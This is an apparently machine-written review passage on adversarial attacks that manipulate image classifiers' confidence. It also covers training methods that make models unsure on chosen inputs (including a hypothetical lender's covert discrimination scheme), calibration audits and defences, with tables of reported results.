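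An operator who tracked the rejection rate would easily notice an attack of this size. If images were independent and the rate held steady at 3%, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 17, so even 100 extra rejections would stand out. Real traffic varies more, though, and an attacker could add the rejections gradually. The reviewers might also notice that most of their queue was clear images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

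A guarantee on the error rate doesn't prevent this kind of overload. Gogulapati chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong, valid only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. With an entropy threshold fitted on 1,000 images, the system accepted 8,482 of 10,000 test images and got about 174 of those wrong. An attacker who only lowered confidence in correct answers would have to make the system refuse about 5,000 more images before the error rate among accepted answers passed 5%. By then the reviewers would have more than 6,500 images instead of about 1,500. Raising confidence could push the error rate past 5% with only about 264 additional wrong answers accepted.

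### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents a confidence-reduction attack on a system in use. The lender in Galil and El-Yaniv's paper, the hospital whose doctors get extra work in the 2023 study by Ledda and colleagues, and the device owners in Hong and colleagues' scenario are all hypothetical. The researchers took all their measurements on standard image collections, using networks they had trained or downloaded.

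Such an attack could also go unrecorded as an attack. If the labels stay correct, the operator sees a busier review queue, a slower service or a higher server bill, all of which can also have ordinary causes. To confirm an attack, the operator would need to compare saved copies of the rejected images with unaltered originals, which may not exist if the attacker controlled the camera.

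## Experiments that train the model to be unsure

The attacks described so far change only the image. Whoever trains a classifier can instead change its weights so that it has low confidence on a chosen kind of image. Developers do this as a safeguard when images are unfamiliar or altered, but a dishonest owner can do it to refuse service to a chosen group.

Most of these methods use the same form of training target, which gives the correct label a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K and each other label (1 − λ)/K, where K is the number of classes. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary training target, and at λ = 0 every class has the same probability. With ten classes, λ = 0.5 gives the correct label 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. The target confidence of 0.6 in *BOSS* corresponds to λ = 0.56, although its search changed the image to fit the target instead of training the classifier.

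### Generating images for the classifier to be unsure about

A digit classifier normally trains on nothing but digits, so nothing in its training discourages high confidence on a photograph of a dog. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, therefore added outliers, images that belong to none of the classes, and trained the classifier to give them equal probabilities. Their loss is:

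−ln p(y | x) + β · KL(U ‖ p(x′))

Here x is an ordinary image with label y, x′ is an outlier, U is the uniform distribution over the classes, and β weights the second term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(U ‖ p) equals −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ − ln K. Apart from the constant ln K, this is the cross-entropy to a uniform target that Ledda and colleagues minimise in their attack, though they change the image's pixels instead of the model's weights.

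The choice of outliers strongly affects where the classifier learns to be unsure. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points on a plane, in a square from −50 to 50 in each direction. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident in the areas around the two classes. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the classifier was unsure everywhere outside the two classes, even in the outer area where it had seen no outliers. They concluded that outliers close to the real data are the most useful.

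To make such outliers, they trained a generative adversarial network along with the classifier. Its discriminator outputs D(x), the probability that an image is real. The joint loss, averaged over real images x and generated images x′, is:

−ln p(y | x) + β · KL(U ‖ p(x′)) + ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(x′))

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Update the discriminator to raise ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(x′)), so that it gets better at telling real images from generated ones.
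2. Update the generator to lower β · KL(U ‖ p(x′)) + ln(1 − D(x′)). This pushes its images towards ones that look real but leave the classifier unsure.
3. Update the classifier to lower −ln p(y | x) + β · KL(U ‖ p(x′)), so that it labels real images correctly and gives generated ones equal probabilities.

In a test on two clusters of points, an ordinary generator covered the clusters, while this generator placed its points around their edges. On MNIST, its images looked less like digits than an ordinary generator's, though some still resembled digits.

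A weakness of the design is that the generator and the classifier both lower the KL term, so training steers the generator towards images that the classifier is already unsure about. The classifier would probably learn more from images that wrongly get high confidence. Lee and colleagues also state that the procedure must converge because it steadily lowers the loss, but this argument fails because the discriminator's step raises the loss.

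The next table shows the share of outliers that a 13-layer network detected by the low confidence of its predictions, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. In the "real outliers" column, the SVHN classifier was trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and the CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN images.

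| Classifier | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Real outliers | Joint training with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

Training the CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about house numbers did not make it unsure about other photographs. Adding the generator helped, but the classifier still missed more than 60% of the outliers in every collection. A CIFAR-10 classifier with an eleventh class for house numbers generalised even worse, detecting 99.6% of the house numbers but practically none of the Tiny ImageNet or LSUN images.

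Joint training raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and left it at 93.8% on SVHN. Lee and colleagues present the method as needing no outside images for training, but they chose β and other settings using 1,000 images from each collection of outliers. An operator facing unknown outliers would not have those images.

### From generated images to generated features

Later researchers moved the search for outliers from pixels to a network's internal features. VOS (2022) and NPOS (2023) generate outliers as features and never turn them into images. DreamOOD (2023) picks unlikely points in feature space and uses a diffusion model to turn them into images. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, argue that an unlikely point need not be near a decision boundary, so they search for the boundary directly:

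1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each image match the numerical representation of its class name in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. A diffusion model can then use the features in place of the name.
2. Move each training image's features in small steps that make the correct label less likely, and count the steps until the predicted label changes. Keep the 5% of images that need the fewest.
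3. Move the features of those images across the boundary, then two steps further.
4. Put the result in place of the class name in a prompt for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and generate an image.
5. Train a classifier on the ordinary images and 100,000 generated ones.

The final step adds a loss that separates ordinary images from generated ones by their "energy", a single score computed from all the logits. It doesn't use a uniform target, so the results measure how well the network detects outliers, not how far its confidence falls.

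The table gives the average share of outliers detected in Liao and colleagues' comparison, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone, ordinary training | 19.9% | 51.9% | 79.0% |
| Generator of Lee and colleagues | 12.6% | 14.6% | 70.1% |
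| VOS | 26.0% | 51.0% | 78.6% |
| NPOS | 53.3% | 56.0% | 78.2% |
| DreamOOD | 59.7% | 61.2% | 78.9% |
| BOOD | 89.3% | 64.6% | 78.0% |

Despite its early success, the 2017 generator did worse than ordinary training on both of these larger tasks, and it lost nine points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. BOOD was far ahead on CIFAR-100, but only 3.4 points ahead of DreamOOD on ImageNet-100. It also detected only 48% of texture photographs there, compared with 91% for NPOS.

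The method needed both to select features near the boundary and to move them across it. When Liao and colleagues moved randomly chosen features instead, the average detection rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 89.3% to 55.7%. When they selected features near the boundary but didn't move them, it fell to 0.4%, and the network usually scored real outliers as more ordinary than ordinary images. This makes sense because the diffusion model would have turned those features into images of the original classes, which the network then learned to treat as outliers.

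Liao and colleagues also found that going too far past the decision boundary was a problem, because the extra steps gradually turned some images into members of another class. An image just across the boundary from cat to dog may be a valid image of a dog, rather than one that belongs to neither class.

### Lowering confidence along the path of an attack

Ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence within the perturbation budget but does not train the classifier to be less confident just outside it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) therefore train the classifier to lose confidence as the perturbation grows, so that a threshold can reject altered images. Chen and colleagues tested this method as CCAT.

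Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, an attack searches within the budget ε for the change δ that gives any wrong label the highest probability. The target for the altered image has the form given at the start, with:

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ρ sets how fast λ falls. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, so λ falls steeply. With ten classes, the target confidence is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 when ‖δ‖∞ is a tenth of the budget ε, 0.15 at a quarter and 0.10 at a half. On CIFAR-10, where ε was 0.03, a tenth of the budget is less than one step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

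The steepness helps explain why Chen and colleagues could make a CCAT classifier refuse almost any digit with a tiny change. If the classifier was trained with the budget of 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used for MNIST, its target confidence falls to 0.55 after a change of only 0.02.

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the classifier accepts 99% of the unaltered images that it labels correctly. They then ran seven kinds of attack, with many random starts, and counted an image as a failure if any attack produced a wrong label with confidence above the threshold. The table gives the error rate among accepted answers. The adversarially trained classifiers in the table were also trained on half unaltered images and could also reject answers.

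| Limit on the attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per pixel value (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| 0.06 per pixel value | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| L2 norm of 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| Total change of 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
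| 10 pixels changed | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |

CCAT's advantage was greatest against types of attack absent from its training. It did worse than adversarial training, and much worse than TRADES, against the CIFAR-10 attack used in its training, though the TRADES network had about ten times as many weights. CCAT also reduced accuracy on unaltered images less than adversarial training did. Without any rejection, its error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training.

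CCAT also produced low confidence on images that look nothing like photographs. An attack started from random noise and searched for images with high confidence, similar to the fooling images described earlier. On CIFAR-10, none of these images passed CCAT's threshold, while 75% passed the adversarially trained network's threshold.

A single attack underestimates CCAT's error rate. On SVHN, the most successful run produced an error rate of 23.6%, but all the runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Since different runs exposed different failures in CCAT, further attacks would probably have exposed more. These error rates also don't count forced refusals.

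### Training a model to refuse a chosen group

An institution that abstains when its classifier is unsure can also train the classifier to be unsure about inputs it chooses. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to keep out certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to have low confidence in their cases, then sends them through long reviews or demands more documents. Some applicants give up, and a regulator sees few outright refusals. Unlike the lender in Galil and El-Yaniv's earlier scenario, which was the victim of an attack, this lender is the attacker and doesn't need to alter any input.

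Outsiders who can tamper with training data can cause a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues cite Lorenz and co-workers (2023), who poisoned training data so that classifiers that can abstain referred many inputs to a fallback, such as a person.

Rabanser and colleagues first prove that there is always a network that lowers confidence only for inputs in a chosen region. The owner defines the region by choosing a range of values for some of the inputs, such as an age under 35. Extra units detect whether each value is above its lower limit and below its upper limit, and another unit is active only when every value is within its limits. For inputs in the region, the network lowers confidence by adding fixed amounts to the logits of the less likely classes. It leaves the logits for all other inputs unchanged.

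This construction adds the same amounts for every input in the region, so it could change some labels. It also needs many extra units for fine control. The practical method, Mirage, trains the network instead. For inputs outside the chosen group, it uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For inputs in the group, it minimises:

KL(p(x) ‖ t)

The target t has the form given at the start, with one fixed λ for the whole group. A λ above zero gives the correct label a slightly higher probability than the others. When Rabanser and colleagues set λ to zero, accuracy on one group fell from 92% to 6%, a drop that any accuracy check would reveal.

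Each experiment started with an ordinary network, corrected its confidence with temperature scaling, and then trained it further with Mirage. The table gives results for two image data sets and two tabular data sets of personal data. λ and the number of classes determine the target confidence. The last column shows the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin that contains the target confidence.

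| Task | Chosen group | Share of test data | Accuracy on group, before and after | Target confidence | ECE, before and after | Gap in target's bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.19 | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace, 12 age groups | White men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.22 | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit, loan repaid or not | Under 35, credit score below 600, wanting a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.60 | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
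| Adult, income above $50,000 or not | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.55 | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy barely changed on the chosen groups or the full test sets. Rabanser and colleagues plot the confidence values rather than giving averages, and the chosen groups cluster near the low targets. If the original network was well calibrated on willows, its average confidence on them was about 0.92, compared with a target of 0.19. After this training, a system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would refuse nearly every willow, even though the network still predicted the right class internally.

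The CIFAR-100 figures suggest that the training also affected images other than willows. Changing one image's confidence can move it from one bin to another, which changes the summed gap between accuracy and confidence in each of those bins by at most 1. Changing 1% of the images can therefore raise the ECE by at most 0.02. The reported rise was 0.116, so most of it must have come from other images. An owner who more carefully limited the change to willows might raise the overall ECE much less.

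### Auditing confidence without seeing the model

An auditor could look for Mirage by testing the model's calibration on labelled data, but the owner may refuse to reveal the model. Rabanser and colleagues' audit, Confidential Guardian, uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party proves a claim about secret information without revealing anything else. The audit works as follows:

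1. The owner commits to a model, which fixes its weights without showing them. For each image in a reference set, the owner proves that the probabilities came from that model.
2. The owner assigns each answer to a confidence bin and keeps encrypted-style running totals of the number of answers, their confidence and the number correct. The proof covers these sums too.
3. The owner proves whether the gap between accuracy and confidence is below a public limit in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

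When the group is small, it is important to check calibration in every confidence bin because the overall ECE may barely change. The willow images could raise the overall ECE by no more than 0.02, but they produce a large gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin around 0.19, where a classifier that wasn't trained to be unsure would make few predictions.

A failed audit does not prove that the owner cheated, since poor calibration has innocent causes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest an ECE limit of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03 to allow for ordinary imperfections. Their own two image classifiers had an ECE of about 0.067 before Mirage, so at least one bin in each had a gap at least that large, and both honest models would have failed. Measured accuracy also varies by chance in small bins. If the true accuracy in a bin is 50%, the auditor needs about 280 answers to bring the standard deviation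 of the measurement down to 0.03.

An owner can make Mirage harder to detect by raising λ, but this makes the attack less precise. On UTKFace, raising λ from 0.15 to 0.8 reduced the gap in the target's bin from 0.33 to 0.09, not far above what a model trained without Mirage might show. The same change increased the overlap between the chosen group's confidence values and everyone else's from 0.11 to 0.91, so a threshold could no longer single out the group.

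The audit also depends on the reference data. Suppose a bin holds 100 well-calibrated images and 100 images from the chosen group, each with a gap of 0.7, so the overall gap is 0.35. If the reference set includes only 10 images from the group, the overall gap falls to 0.06. Rabanser and colleagues removed growing shares of the chosen group from their reference sets and found that detection became steadily less reliable. Even with the whole group removed, the model was still slightly underconfident, which they attribute to low confidence spilling over to similar inputs.

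It is therefore safer if the auditor, not the owner, supplies the data, though collecting data the owner has never seen costs more. The auditor also needs a good idea of which groups might be targets. The proof applies only to the committed model, so someone must check that the institution uses that model for its customers.

The time and communication the proof requires are another obstacle for large image networks. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the Credit model on a laptop. For the UTKFace network, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, their reference set of 4,741 faces would require about 18 days and 6 terabytes of communication on one such machine.

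### When the low confidence is accurate

Lee and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues, and the owner who uses Mirage all train a classifier to spread its probability more evenly across the classes. This training is abuse rather than protection when the classifier would be wrong less often than its lowered confidence implies.

A classifier should assign equal probability to every class when an outlier has no correct label. Training it to do so need not harm calibration on ordinary images. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 18.5% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3% to 5.1% on SVHN. Low confidence is a mistake only for generated images that do belong to a class, such as the more digit-like ones.

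CCAT's low confidence on an altered image is appropriate if an attacker chose the change to produce a wrong label, but not if the change is harmless noise of the same size and the predicted label is still correct. An example from Stutz and colleagues shows how the two cases can conflict. There are only two possible inputs, each with a different, certain label, and an attacker can turn either into the other. If one input makes up 70% of the data, adversarial training assigns its label to both and is wrong 30% of the time. CCAT can label both correctly, because an altered input has a uniform target and so doesn't count in favour of the wrong label. But the uniform targets also lower its confidence in these certain labels. With equal weight on altered and unaltered inputs, the best confidence is 0.85 for the common input and 0.65 for the rare one.

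Mirage deliberately lowers the classifier's confidence on a chosen group of people while keeping its predictions accurate, because the owner needs accuracy even on the people the classifier refuses. This mismatch can be detected with labelled examples from that group, but not from a single output.

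## Trials of defences

A defender can correct a network's confidence scores without changing the network, or retrain it so that small changes to an image affect its output less. Obadinma and colleagues tried both approaches against their maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones without changing any predicted label. They used the query-only version of the attack, with their usual limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value.

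Several of their defences change only the network's output. Ordinary temperature scaling uses a single constant. They also tried a multi-domain version, which fits separate constants for clean images and for images from underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, then uses the network's internal features to estimate which constant a new image needs. Splines fit a smooth curve that converts each confidence into a better-calibrated one. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) slightly alters the logits to send a query-only attack in the wrong direction. The table also includes compression scaling and two kinds of adversarial training, explained below. Each ECE cell gives the value before and after the attack.

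| Defence | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50: accuracy | ECE | Traffic signs, ResNet-50: accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100, ViT: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052, 0.606 | 0.972 | 0.019, 0.419 | 0.935 | 0.064, 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034, 0.643 | 0.972 | 0.019, 0.396 | 0.938 | 0.014, 0.568 |
| Multi-domain scaling | 0.880 | 0.068, 0.617 | 0.972 | 0.028, 0.468 | 0.938 | 0.026, 0.542 |
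| Splines | 0.876 | 0.020, 0.681 | 0.972 | 0.018, 0.129 | 0.938 | 0.023, 0.405 |
| AAA | 0.880 | 0.038, 0.225 | 0.972 | 0.023, 0.071 | 0.938 | 0.106, 0.200 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035, 0.431 | 0.962 | 0.017, 0.160 | 0.886 | 0.066, 0.519 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048, 0.504 | 0.968 | 0.020, 0.324 | 0.922 | 0.026, 0.537 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051, 0.218 | 0.972 | 0.019, 0.097 | 0.938 | 0.044, 0.137 |

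The accuracies of the defended classifiers are all multiples of 0.002, which suggests that each classifier was tested once on 500 images. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore mean little.

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images but did almost nothing under attack, because a temperature that suits clean images need not suit images whose top two classes nearly tie. The multi-domain version was fitted using attacked images but did hardly better. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising which attack, if any, had altered an image.

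Splines gave the worst result of all on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, but one of the better ones on traffic signs. The traffic-sign classifier is right 97% of the time, so a curve fitted to its outputs on clean images may raise almost any confidence to a high value. This explanation is a guess, but compression scaling is designed to have the same effect.

AAA did well in every column, though the trial's conditions favour it. AAA leaves the network's weights unchanged, so an attacker who has them can compute gradients on the original network and ignore the altered logits.

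### Compression scaling

Compression scaling starts from the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and usually confident, so that an attack does most of its harm by lowering confidence. The defence raises it again:

1. Divide the range of confidence into equal bins, and pair each with a narrower bin near the top of the range. Obadinma and colleagues mostly used the top three or four of 15 bins for this.
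2. Find the bin that contains the image's confidence, and how far up that bin it lies.
3. Set the new confidence equally far up the paired bin.
4. Find the temperature that makes the softmax give this new confidence, and divide the image's logits by it.

The paper does not specify how the bins are paired. If three equal bins cover the whole range and map in order onto the top three of 15 bins, a confidence of p becomes 0.8 + 0.2p. This would raise the confidence for the handwritten 7, after its logit drops to 2.1, from 0.347 to 0.869. The change requires a temperature of about 0.053 and lowers the entropy from 1.80 to 0.39 nats, while the label stays the same.

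This exact version of the rule can't have been used everywhere, because it would raise ResNet-50's mean confidence on clean CIFAR-100 images to about 0.98. That implies an ECE of at least 0.10, but the reported value is 0.051. The rule does explain the good results under attack, because it keeps every confidence at 0.8 or above. A correct answer therefore adds at most 0.2 to the calibration error, and most answers are correct.

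The attack probably received the model's output before it was rescaled. Its median query count on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50 was 39, close to the 41.5 it needed without a defence. If it had received the rescaled output, in which the leading class was always above 0.8, it could not have reached the near-tie at which it stops on correct answers. An attacker who knew of the defence could aim for an exact tie, because no temperature separates two equal logits.

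### Why rescaling cannot repair the order

No rule that preserves the order of the confidences can undo attack B, as the earlier ten-image example showed. The attack left the correct answers at 0.55 and the wrong ones at 0.65, and the rule 0.8 + 0.2p raises these to 0.91 and 0.93. The ECE falls from 0.49 to 0.26, but the AURC stays at 0.486 because the wrong answers still rank above the correct ones.

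The operator could keep the system's decisions the same by raising the threshold from 0.7 to its rescaled equivalent, 0.94. If the threshold stays at 0.7, the system accepts every image. Even without an attack, that includes the two errors in the example that it would otherwise have sent to a person.

Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence, since the new confidence depends on all the logits, but the effect is tiny in practice. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones in 16 combinations of network and data set. The average AUROC was 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling.

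Obadinma and colleagues suggest that an operator who uses compression scaling could still reject a fixed share of images, those with the lowest confidence. This relies on their assumption that the attack leaves much of the confidence ranking intact. The maximum miscalibration attack is designed to reverse that ranking, and for this trial they report only ECE and KS errors, which don't measure how much of the ranking survives.

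Compression scaling also raises confidence that ought to be low. A character that half of all readers take for a 5 and half for an S should get a confidence of 0.5, but the rule gives it 0.90. It raises the confidence for an out-of-distribution image from 0.20 to 0.84. The calibration tests contain few such images, so these errors barely affect the defence's results in the table. In a hospital that refers uncertain scans to a doctor, scans like these would most need referral.

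### Training on attacked images

Obadinma and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial training by training models only on images from a label-changing attack with a budget of 0.1, twice that of the attack used in the trial. The training helped on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 lost nine points of accuracy and still had an ECE of 0.431.

Their own variant replaces the label-changing attack with two attacks on confidence:

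1. For each batch, run the full-access underconfidence attack and the overconfidence attack on every image, ten steps each, keeping the predicted label.
2. Compute the training loss on both sets of altered images and add the two.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum. The unaltered images take no part.

This reduced accuracy less but also gave less protection, in all three columns of the table. It may have trained on images that were too easy, since the full-access attack had lowered confidence on CIFAR-100 much less than the query-only attack then used to test it. Two other training methods, one that penalises the gap between confidence and accuracy and one that favours flat regions of the loss, left the ECE on CIFAR-100 at about 0.6.

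The trial also included three networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks that resist label-changing attacks. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised their ECE from 0.137 to 0.248, from 0.190 to 0.209 and from 0.185 to 0.214. The undefended ResNet-50's ECE rose by 0.55. However, the three networks were right on only 62–69% of images, and their calibration was poor before the attack. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that they are unsuitable where calibration matters.

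### Averaging two networks

An attack built on one network may work less well on another, so the same researchers averaged the outputs of a ResNet-50 and a ViT on CIFAR-100. They altered the images to lower the ViT's confidence and ran the pair on them. Mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with the query-only attack and to 0.637 with the full-access attack.

After the full-access attack, the pair's calibration errors were low (ECE 0.048, KS error 0.014) only because its accuracy had fallen along with its confidence. The KS error is at least as large as the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, so accuracy must have been between 0.62 and 0.65, down from at least 0.90. The attack kept the ViT's labels but turned at least a quarter of the pair's answers from right to wrong. When the ViT is close to a tie, the ResNet's output determines the pair's answer, and the altered images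 probably caused errors in the ResNet too.

This attacker did not account for the ResNet. Galil and El-Yaniv's full-access attack on a whole ensemble, described earlier, suggests that an attacker who accounted for it would do more damage.

### Twenty-three adversarially trained networks

Ledda and colleagues took 15 networks for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet from the same leaderboard and attacked 8,000 images from each data set. To measure each image's uncertainty span, they ran 150 steps of projected gradient descent in each direction, with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255.

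The results below exclude one CIFAR-10 network, whose mean span of only 0.149 nats is the unreliable figure mentioned earlier. This network computes its output by solving a differential equation, which can defeat gradient-based attacks, and the best known attack on its labels uses images made on a different network.

The mean span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 nats for the remaining 14 CIFAR-10 networks (0.15 to 0.40 after division by ln K) and from 1.348 to 2.272 nats for the ImageNet networks (0.20 to 0.33). The table shows the networks with the smallest and largest mean spans for each data set, along with the CIFAR-10 network that best resists label changes. A positive signed ECE means that a network is underconfident.

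| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under label-changing attack | Mean span (nats) | Signed ECE, clean | After raising entropy | After lowering entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | +0.39 | +0.44 | +0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | +0.27 | +0.34 | +0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | +0.15 | +0.33 | +0.04 |
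| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | +0.06 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

Of the 22 networks, 21 were underconfident on clean images, as the two-class theory predicts. The ResNet-18 in the first row is an extreme case. Its accuracy is 86% and its signed ECE is +0.39, so its mean confidence on clean images is only about 0.47. An attacker can't lower this confidence much further, which largely explains why the network's span is the narrowest.

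Resistance to label changes predicted the span poorly, and Ledda and colleagues report only a slight correlation between the two. The WideResNet-28-10 keeps its label under attack more often than the ResNet-18 does, yet its span is almost three times as wide. The same WideResNet did worst in a further test, in which six networks used entropy to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from 800 images of unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. When an attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, this network's AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348, while those of the other five stayed between 0.64 and 0.68.

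The attack also affects images unevenly, which the averages don't show. Under the entropy-raising attack, images on four of the CIFAR-10 networks split into two groups. One group stayed near 0.1 nats and the other rose to about 1.6 nats, 70% of the maximum. Three ImageNet networks had a similar high-entropy group at about 5.2 nats, or 75% of the maximum. An attacker who wants refusals could concentrate on the images whose entropy rises sharply, even where the mean span is 0.6 nats, which an operator might consider tolerable.

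### Why the two trials disagree

Obadinma and colleagues find serious limits in every defence they tried, while Ledda and colleagues conclude that an operator can rely on existing adversarially trained networks and needs no special defence. Their attacks differ in several ways:

| | Obadinma and colleagues | Ledda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Query-only | Full access |
| Budget per pixel value | About 13/255 | 8/255 or 4/255 |
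| Predicted label | Must stay the same | May change |
| Correct labels | Needed | Not needed |
| Main measure | ECE after the attack | Range of entropy |
| Undefended networks | Included | None |

The last row matters most. All 23 networks had adversarial training, so the second trial cannot show how much narrower their spans are than those of ordinary networks. Ledda and colleagues say that undefended models break down completely under such attacks, but they base this on their earlier work. The first trial provides better evidence for their claim, because ECE rose by 0.55 for an ordinary network and by 0.02 to 0.11 for the leaderboard networks.

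Both trials include networks trained with a 2022 method of Pang and co-workers, and their measurements on these networks agree quite well. On CIFAR-100, Obadinma and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.185 before their attack and 0.214 after it. On CIFAR-10, Ledda and colleagues measured a signed ECE of +0.20 on clean images and +0.26 after an attack that raised the entropy. Obadinma and colleagues count the high initial ECE as a failure, while Ledda and colleagues count the small change as a success.

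Recalibrating an adversarially trained network on clean images could combine both benefits, but it would lose some of the protection. Neither trial tested this combination. In the earlier two-class example, adversarial training lowered the confidence on a clean image from 0.90 to 0.74, and an attack lowered it further to 0.54. A temperature of 0.48 restores the clean value to 0.90 but raises the attacked value to only 0.58, so the attack now lowers confidence by 0.32 instead of 0.20. The same attack on an undefended network, from 0.90 to 0.54, lowers it by 0.36. Most of the apparent stability in this example therefore came from underconfidence. It is not known how much of the stability of the 23 real networks has the same cause, but measuring their spans again after recalibration would show this.

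### Checking whether an answer survives small changes

Another family of defences makes small, harmless changes to the incoming image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh tested a version with five fixed changes (a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, a light blur and JPEG compression) and one random change, faint noise. Their consistency score combines how often the label stays the same with how little the confidence changes. The method needs seven runs of the network per image and made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

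On clean images, the score was worse than plain confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC for the 16 combinations mentioned above was 0.819, against 0.876 for confidence. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let m be the gap between the two highest logits and Δ the list of changes that a perturbation makes to the logits. The label can change only if:

m ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖₂

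For the original 7, the gap is 3, so the logits must move by at least 2.12. The network's output already contains the gap, so a consistency check can add information only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right answers with the same gap. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

The check was more useful against label-changing attacks, which can make the network very confident in a wrong answer. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Kalita and Singh then tested four of the networks against an attacker who knew of the check and also tried to keep the new label stable under all six changes. The results that follow are for a budget of 4/255.

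| Weight the attacker gives to stability | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

This attacker could evade the check only by giving up nearly all his successes. The trade-off may not apply to confidence reduction, because every attack in the study aimed to change the label. When the attack on the 7 lowers its logit to 2.1, the gap shrinks to 0.1, and a movement of 0.07 in the logits is enough to flip the answer. The image would then fail the consistency check as well as the confidence threshold. The check therefore helps an attacker who wants the system to refuse the image, as Chen and colleagues found with their own consistency-based defence.

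A classifier whose confidence is low on every image can still pass the consistency check. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network for only 50 steps, which gave an accuracy of 79% and a mean confidence of 0.255. Its consistency score was 0.945, compared with 0.955 for the fully trained version. Its logits were all small and moved little. An operator therefore cannot use consistency to judge whether low confidence is justified.

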